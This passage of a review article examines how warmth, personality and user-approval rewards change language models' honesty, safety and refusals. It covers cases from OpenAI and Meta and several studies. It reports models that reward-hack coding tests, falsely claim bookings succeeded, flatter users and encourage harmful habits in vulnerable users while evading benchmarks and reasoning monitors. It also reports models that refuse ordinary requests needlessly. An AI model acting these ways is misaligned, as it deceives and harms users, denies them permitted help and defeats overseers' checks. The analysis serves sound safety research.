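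They also tested two alternatives. In one, GPT-4o rewrote only the users' messages, making them sound blunt and sceptical, a style psychologists call low agreeableness. In the other, it also rewrote the replies to be warm and calming. The aim was to give the model examples of staying friendly under pressure without giving in. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Blunt users, original replies | Blunt users, warm and calm replies |
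|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38% | 52% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 36% | 32% | 27% |

Warmth training raised the success rate on two models and lowered it on the other two, so the paper's general claim that warmth training weakens safety is too strong. In a second test, with 265 adversarial prompts, it raised the rate of harmful responses on only one model. Llama complied with nearly every prompt before training, so its rate could hardly rise.

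Stronger evidence of harm comes from EmpatheticDialogues, a set of conversations about people's feelings. Training on it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 40% to 75% on Qwen, from 60% to 88% on Mistral and from 37% to 59% on SmolLM3. However, Cheung and Yang did not do a matching training run on equally casual conversations without the empathy, and they cite earlier work in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals.

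Several differences could explain the disagreement with the Oxford team. Cheung and Yang used smaller models and a learning rate 20 times as high as the Oxford team used for its open models. They also counted refusals by searching for about 30 stock phrases, whereas the Oxford team used GPT-4o as a judge. The phrase search is a poor way to score models whose training has changed how they apologise, because it counts any answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal and an unusually worded refusal as compliance.

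Shi and colleagues' results suggest a small effect. They compared models trained on warm replies with models trained on the original ones, using 700 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Training on warm replies was associated with a share of safe responses 5 percentage points lower for Llama, 3 points lower for DeepSeek and 2 points higher for Qwen3. Together, the three studies show no consistent effect of warm rewriting on refusals.

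Training on blunt users paired with warm and calm replies lowered the success rate on all four models compared with training on the warm replies alone, though only Llama's improvement is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The method relies more on safety supervision than Cheung and Yang suggest, because the instructions for rewriting the replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed. But the version that didn't rewrite the replies had no such instruction and was even safer on three of the four models. However, it didn't reliably make the models warmer.

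Cheung and Yang did not test over-refusal, and their examples suggest that they should have, because some of the apparent safety may be a loss of helpfulness. When asked for methods of torture, one model trained on their full recipe responded that it was not sure what "to torture someone" meant. In a five-turn conversation about a security tool, it gave much the same general description in answer to every question, including an innocent one about the tool's features.

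They also looked for a link between warmth and compliance inside the models by estimating two directions in each model's internal activity, one separating warm from neutral answers and the other separating compliance from refusal. In three of the four models, the two directions were almost unrelated before training, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.07, and ordinary warmth training brought them no closer together. This gives little support to the idea that making a model warmer automatically makes it more compliant.

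### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

The simplest approach is to ask for warmth only where it is appropriate. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the Oxford team's warmth instructions for every question, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, although the scoring required an exact match and so penalised some correct answers that were worded differently. When the prompt asked for empathy on emotional topics and directness on factual ones, the score was 75%. But the model then showed too little empathy on counselling questions, scoring 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when it was told to avoid emotional language altogether. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures with the selective prompt.

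Asking for accuracy can also overcorrect for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in long conversations. A prompt to prioritise accuracy made every model less sycophantic, but it also made them fail more often when the user deserved validation. About half of these new failures were severe. In the benchmark, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, which shows a limit of the *Nature* tests, since they used single questions.

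Shi and colleagues then tried different training data, using 4,803 prompts on subjects close to their tests. They had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout, and the other used a tone suited to the subject, such as firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support. Even the models trained on the uniformly warm answers lost at most 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA.

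This doesn't show that warmth has no effect on accuracy, because the increase in warmth may have been too small to reduce accuracy much. On the counselling questions, the Llama and DeepSeek versions of these models scored only about 0.1 points higher than before training, and the Qwen3 version scored 0.4 lower. Training on the warm ShareGPT replies had raised Llama's score by 0.8 points and DeepSeek's by 0.9. However, the warm models usually scored highest on the team's own empathy measures.

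Uniformly warm models also did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. They scored 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for models that varied their tone. The test has only 125 prompts, and the firm answers may have taught the varied-tone models to correct people as well as to sound firm. Still, this result from the critics' own experiments is evidence that a warm tone in the wrong place can reduce honesty.

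### From imitation to a warmth reward

A model trained to imitate example answers also copies any errors or agreement in them, and its training has no accuracy score to correct it if warmth makes its own answers worse. A reward mixture can include such a score, which might prevent the damage. But it could also do more damage, because the model generates answers that no example contained and training reinforces whichever ones the warmth judge scores highly. The 7-point loss is therefore not an estimate of the effect of a warmth reward at any particular weight. It applies more directly to companies that build companion apps by fine-tuning an existing model, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

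In one small experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages. The reward combined a judge model's empathy score, a general quality term with a weight of 0.5, and a small penalty for text beyond 768 tokens. After 500 steps, the counselling score had risen from 3.6 to 3.9, but TriviaQA accuracy had fallen from 35% to 29% and the MASK honesty score from 26% to 20%. Mathematics, TruthfulQA and the share of safe responses did not change, and sycophancy barely changed.

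The pattern resembles the *Nature* result, but the evidence is weak. The drop on MASK is only seven or eight prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop on TriviaQA is somewhat stronger evidence, though it again depends on exact matching. There was only one training run and no control without the empathy score, so the decline could come from another part of the training. The quality term included a rating for accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against. Both teams suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but neither has yet tested this with an accuracy reward based on verified answers.

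## A reward for one ChatGPT personality that affected the others

In April 2026, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the reward for its optional Nerdy personality. The habit had also appeared in conversations with people who had never chosen that personality. Unlike the warmth study, this case involves a style reward in the reinforcement learning of a commercial product. However, only a verbal habit spread, and OpenAI reported no effect on honesty or refusals.

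### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

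The habit became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced it to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users found the instruction within days of the model's release in April, and that OpenAI then explained the cause publicly.

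### How OpenAI found the reward

The first clue came from production traffic, where the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)).

This didn't yet show that the reward was responsible, because the personality's instructions asked for "playful use of language" and a model could mention goblins just by following them. With help from Codex, OpenAI's researchers took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared how the rewards scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they scored answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

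Keeping the task the same rules out a simple mistake, since a reward could otherwise seem to favour goblins only because questions about fantasy novels score well. The comparison also measures what the covariance rule needs. If a share p of the answers contain the word, then

Cov(word, score) = p(1 − p) · (average score with the word − average score without it)

While the word is rare, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so each training step multiplies the word's frequency by roughly the same factor. If that factor is 1.01, the word takes about 460 steps to go from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, and about 240 more to reach one in ten. A habit that grows like this can go unnoticed for most of a training run and then seem to appear suddenly.

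OpenAI gave neither the size of the score difference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the audit covered only 21, chance would produce 16 or more positive datasets about 1.3% of the time, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

It is less clear whether the word itself earned the extra score, because answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again would have settled this. The distinction makes little difference to how the word spread, but it matters for the remedy, because filtering out the words leaves the rest of the rewarded style in place.

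### How far the habit spread

OpenAI tracked the two words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rates themselves could still differ greatly. If both doubled, a rate of 10% with the prompt would become 20%, and a rate of 0.1% without it would become 0.2%. Training would produce this pattern if it made each word more likely by a similar factor whatever the prompt. The pattern also explains how the habit could spread beyond the Nerdy personality and still be concentrated there.

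This is the most direct evidence of spillover in the case, but it lacks a control run without the Nerdy reward. Another reward that applied to all prompts could have raised both rates. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

In the released models, the habit was spread much less evenly across personalities. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 found that goblin mentions rose about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality, eightfold under Quirky and nearly fourfold under Friendly. They rose by 64% under the default personality and fell under Efficient and Professional. The two models differed in more than this one reward, so the figures don't isolate its effect. They suggest that most users saw a modest increase, and that an instruction to be brisk or formal could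 outweigh the habit.

OpenAI also published no absolute rates or error bars. But if each response counts at most once, the 78-to-1 ratio means the rate in the other responses could not have exceeded 1.3%, even if every Nerdy response mentioned a goblin, and it was presumably far lower.

A habit this rare is easy to miss in a quick test. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, a LessWrong post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, described an hour spent trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins, with ten answers per prompt. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one answer, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The post took this as evidence that reinforcement learning was not the cause. But at a rate of 1.3%, there is about an 88% chance that none of ten answers would mention goblins. OpenAI could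 detect the change because it could count words across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

### Why the habit outlived the personality

GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy responses. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which some rewarded answers contain goblins, developers reuse those answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model becomes even more likely to produce the word. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained goblins and gremlins, and further work identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as words of the same kind. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

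The loop could also explain how the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. If a developer stores an answer written under the Nerdy prompt and later trains the next model on it without that prompt, that model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not say whether this happened, or whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward, so the share of the increase that came from reused data is unknown. Training the same model on the same examples with the creature words filtered out would have separated the effect of the reused data from that of the reward.

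The instruction added to Codex hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to switch the instruction off. Such instructions may not hide a habit completely. In a small experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse anything harmful, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

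### Other habits that turn up in the wrong place

Deployed models have other misplaced habits that do affect honesty and refusals, though nobody has tied them to a style reward. For *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong context. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". GPT-5.1 answered a casual question with code, apparently because the question repeated the word "if".

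The search ended with 75 prompts per model and type of failure. For needless refusals, all 75 succeeded on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% on Google's Gemini 3 and 1% on Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily a search can find failures and are weak evidence of how often users encounter them. Murray and colleagues attribute these failures to patterns in the training data that link a behaviour to surface features of a prompt, but they could trace the causes only in Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data.

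### Does behaviour trained under one prompt stay there?

Zhao and colleagues recreated the goblins in a controlled setting. They had a small model answer varied requests and include a goblin in every answer, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate those answers. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, including the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then tested each model under its training prompt and the others.

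How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% with others, a gap of 17 percentage points. When it learned the habit under the Nerdy sentence, the gap was 62 points, so the habit was almost entirely confined to that prompt.

This seems to contradict what happened at OpenAI, but a further experiment may reconcile the two. The team trained the same behaviour first with no system prompt and then under a persona. The table gives the results, averaged over three personas. Each cell shows the rate under the persona prompt, followed by the average rate under other prompts.

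| Behaviour | Trained with no prompt only | Trained under persona only | Both, in that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 40.2% / 46.4% | 63.8% / 0.4% | 72.8% / 68.0% |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | 60.5% / 52.3% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 77.5% / 70.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 74.2% / 64.5% | 78.0% / 27.0% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

On a fresh model, persona training left the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts at 0.4%. On a model that already had the habit, the same training raised that rate from 46% to 68%. ChatGPT may have resembled the second model. If reused answers had already given the default model a mild tendency to mention goblins, each further round of Nerdy training could have strengthened that tendency across personalities. OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm this.

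For honesty, the second row is more worrying than the first. The models learned to praise users who proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and were then tested on whether they would also confirm a wrong one. After persona training alone, they confirmed wrong answers 46% of the time under other prompts. The table has no figures for the untrained models, so they may already have done this to some extent before training. Still, the goblin mentions spread far less than the other two behaviours, so the spread of an odd word may be a poor guide to how far a rewarded tendency to agree would spread.

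Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to a default persona that influences the model under every prompt. In their account, if a training prompt produces internal activity close to the default's, training changes the part they share and the behaviour spreads. The distance between the two, measured before fine-tuning, correlated with how narrowly the behaviour stayed with its prompt, averaging 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama over four behaviours. They also moved the playful persona towards the default by training it to reproduce the model's default responses to ordinary web text. A goblin habit trained in afterwards spread only somewhat more, but the gap between prompts in confirming wrong answers shrank from 26 points to 6. The distance can therefore help a developer rank prompts by risk, but it can't predict how far a given habit will spread.

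All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning. The study's one reinforcement learning experiment used a coding task with a loophole: the model could earn full reward by writing a program that defined its own empty test. The team trained Qwen with GRPO under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The trained model cheated on 50% of problems under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating, so the reward's effect was not confined to the training prompt. But a programmer persona is a natural default for coding problems, and every problem mentioned the function that made cheating possible, so the result might differ for a more distinctive personality.

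Even when a behaviour seems confined to certain prompts, other prompts that don't ask for it may trigger it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models learned to write insecure code under a prompt that requested it, to tie the behaviour to the request. A later prompt saying "You write secure code" could still trigger misbehaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie the behaviour to an invented token, but it could be triggered without the token. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with 20% insecure code. The model gave almost no malicious answers to standard test questions, but 22% of its answers were malicious when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Testing with and without the training prompt, as OpenAI did, would miss misbehaviour that only other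 prompts trigger.

### Keeping a trained style in its place

One remedy is to apply a KL penalty where the new behaviour should not appear. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and penalized any change in its answers when it had no system prompt. The rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%. Mixing in the model's own earlier answers worked about as well.

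In the coding experiment, the same kind of penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt, including the one used in training. That is desirable when the behavior is cheating, but a developer who rewards a personality wants the model to keep it under that personality's prompt. The study did not test the penalty with a style reward in reinforcement learning.

Another option is to train the model on examples of what it should do instead, under many other prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used training data in which most examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French but entirely in capitals. When they paired every example with a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, the trait still appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. It appeared much less in all six of their set-ups when they took the 5%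 of examples without the unwanted trait, paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for it, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training run.

In a set-up where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, pairing the clean examples with varied prompts reduced the leak, while using a single standard assistant prompt made it worse. The leak also grew substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues included examples with the unwanted trait among the clean ones. This is a particular danger for a developer whose ordinary training data already contain the trait, as the data for GPT-5.5 did.

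## User approval as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but OpenAI has never published an experiment that isolates the cause. Meta has published an experiment on a similar reward with real users, but it did not measure flattery.

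### The GPT-4o update

When a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT called the material "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal". OpenAI admitted that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs reward probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not say what the primary signal was. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no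 evidence that it does so in general.

The finished model generally did well on fixed test sets and in an A/B test, in which the company gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it.

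The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. If training on approval teaches a model to win approval, the model will score well on a test that measures approval.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

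### How two harmless changes can do harm together

Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. A developer who tests the signals only one at a time may therefore approve both without seeing that together they reverse the outcome.

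A sensitive test could still give some warning. If the two answers start out equally likely and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.25, the flattering answer's share of their combined probability is 2% under the primary reward alone. Adding one new signal raises it to 17%, and adding both raises it to 69%. Counting flattering answers would reveal the first increase, but OpenAI's launch tests included no such count.

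The example fits OpenAI's account, and the covariance rule implies that account too, since the effects of separate rewards on a trait add up. But OpenAI identified only the thumbs signal as a reward, so memory and fresher data would have to act in other ways, for instance by giving the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI also called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no control runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs reward was necessary for the flattery, sufficient for it, or a minor contributor.

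### What reporters found later

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They reported that engineers built many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day when they used it.

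The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. The team set up a chat channel to discuss this, but OpenAI put the metrics first. By then, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, although some staff had at first questioned why usage should matter at all.

User approval therefore influenced HH twice, through the training reward and through the choice among finished versions. Choosing the version with the best return rate is also optimisation, like picking the highest-scoring of several watermarked answers. It can favour flattery even if no training reward does.

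According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation is simpler than OpenAI's public one but compatible with it, since a heavily weighted approval signal can overpower the primary reward.

Neither explanation accounts for the sycophancy already present in the late-March model that OpenAI restored. Chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", but OpenAI went back to the March version to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima cites people involved in the training, who said that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. User approval may therefore have shaped the model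 well before the April update, in which case removing the thumbs reward would have fixed only part of the problem.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025 and was less validating. Its system card, the safety report published with it, lists "minimizing sycophancy" among OpenAI's significant advances. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and after protests OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and did not retire it until February 2026. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to reward approval. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

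OpenAI has since brought its tests closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and automatically labelled the results for safety-relevant behaviour. It used the same check to estimate rates of disallowed content with GPT-5.5. The check would also suit measuring sycophancy, because the prompts come from people who want real advice. But it would miss flattery that builds up over several turns, because an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation.

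### Meta's test with real users

Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the predicted "Love" reaction, and randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
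|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give a Love reaction to about one message in 1,000, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 280 extra reactions per million messages. The increase is still far too large to be due to chance.

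Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at the highest weight as 16%, but percentages mean little here because the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 points is easier to interpret, since under the Bradley–Terry formula it corresponds to annotators preferring the control model's answer about 56% of the time. The smaller difference at the lower weight corresponds to about 52%.

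Part of that loss may come from helpfulness having a smaller share of the total reward weight, rather than from what the Love reward measures. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed the same, so adding a Love weight of 0.3 cut the share for helpfulness from 70% to 54%. Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a fixed optimisation budget. A control run that gave the same extra weight to a neutral task would separate the two effects.

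The effects on refusals are small. At the lower weight, the model broke safety rules slightly more often and refused harmless requests slightly less often, which is expected because the reward tends to be lower for refusals. But tripling the weight didn't increase either effect. These differences could be due to chance, since there was only one training run per weight and the number of test prompts isn't stated.

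Nobody tested the three models for honesty or sycophancy. The Love reward did little to protect accuracy, since Han and colleagues found its reward model poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It mainly changed tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length stayed within 2% of the control's. Factual errors in answers to upset or mistaken users would have been worth measuring, given what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to sound warm.

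The most visible side effect was unwanted goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest Love weight learned to end conversations that the user hadn't finished, and it said goodbye repeatedly when someone typed gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest giving the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which resembles the threshold the NVIDIA team put on its length reward. They expect this to allow goodbyes the user wants and discourage others, but they left it for future work.

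### Clicks, return visits and time spent

Meta's models ended conversations early, while OpenAI's tone team complained that HH prolonged them. Both companies were pursuing user approval, but they measured different things. A reaction button records how someone felt about one message, whereas a return visit depends on the whole conversation and on the person's life outside it. Time spent rises when a chatbot holds the user's interest, but also when it takes more replies than necessary to answer a question.

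Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they are correlated with return visits. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearted messages on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. This may be because people who already like the product give more hearts. Ten points is also an enormous difference for a reaction that averages 0.1%. Even if hearts caused people to return, the increase of 0.028 points at the highest Love weight would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues didn't report return rates for the three versions, so it is unclear whether the extra hearts came with more visits or, given all the goodbyes, fewer.

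They also warn that return visits are hard to predict from a single answer, which makes them difficult to use as a training reward. Companies can still use return visits to choose between finished models, as OpenAI did with HH.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH also did well on daily returns, so a reward for coming back might have favoured the same behaviour. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of many, but people may also return because they have become dependent on it.

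Heavy use is an even worse measure of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that the extra time harmed them. But rewarding a model for time spent would treat all those hours as success.

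### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it to produce more of the answers these users approved of and fewer of the others, and repeated the process.

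They ran this training in four settings and found a different problem in each.

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for habits such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the software that made reservations always failed. The model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, got advice that left out the risks.
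- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so they split the users into two groups. "Gameable" users had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others had independent characters and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

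The optimum is separate for each prompt, so the best-rewarded answer to a gameable user is the same however rare such users are. Suppose encouraging a harmful habit earns +1 from gameable users and −1 from the rest, and sound advice earns the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns 0.96 on average, while encouraging the habit only in that 2% earns 1.00. A company that watches only the average would see a slight improvement. Rare prompts get little training, so it wasn't obvious that the model would learn to target these users, but it did.

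Standard tests mostly missed the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Benchmarks don't usually contain the personal details that triggered the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. One of these was the PKU data that Xu and colleagues used for their watermark. This mixture is the closest the study comes to combining approval with a second objective. In the therapy setting, the added examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, but they improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

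Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the damage, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking service, filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations but led it to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

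When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would have found few. Harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, as well as in Llama. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to show whether more turns make manipulation worse.

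### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied approval from an audience instead of from the user. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini judged them as 20 people with different biographies. The model then learned to imitate the message that most of the 20 preferred. In a second version of the method, it also learned to predict their comments.

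El and Zou measured misbehaviour by giving GPT-4o each message with the original product description, biography or article and asking it to flag problems. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article's figure was at least 78.

The table covers the models that also learned from comments. "Gain" is a trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. Flags mark misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. A second set of runs used demographic profiles instead of the biographies.

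| Task and model | Gain | Flagged messages, before and after | Gain, second audience | Change in flagged share, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% (+40%) | 7.8 | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% (+14%) | 7.1 | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% (+27%) | 4.9 | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% (+26%) | 7.1 | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% (+189%) | 5.7 | +77% |
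| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% (−29%) | 5.8 | −3% |

The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater than it is by pairing gains and harms from different models. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from two versions of Llama trained by different methods. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures, 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model.

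Many of the large percentages also come from small counts. Each test used 1,024 messages, and the 40% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen was an increase from about 9 flagged pitches to 13. The paper's error margins cover only how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied over three passes, not how much the counts would change with different products. By a rough calculation, only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

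With the second audience, the models gained just as much approval overall, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric rose with both audiences. El and Zou count populist rhetoric as a harm, though not everyone would. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by about a quarter with the first audience but, averaged over both models and both training methods, did not rise with the second.

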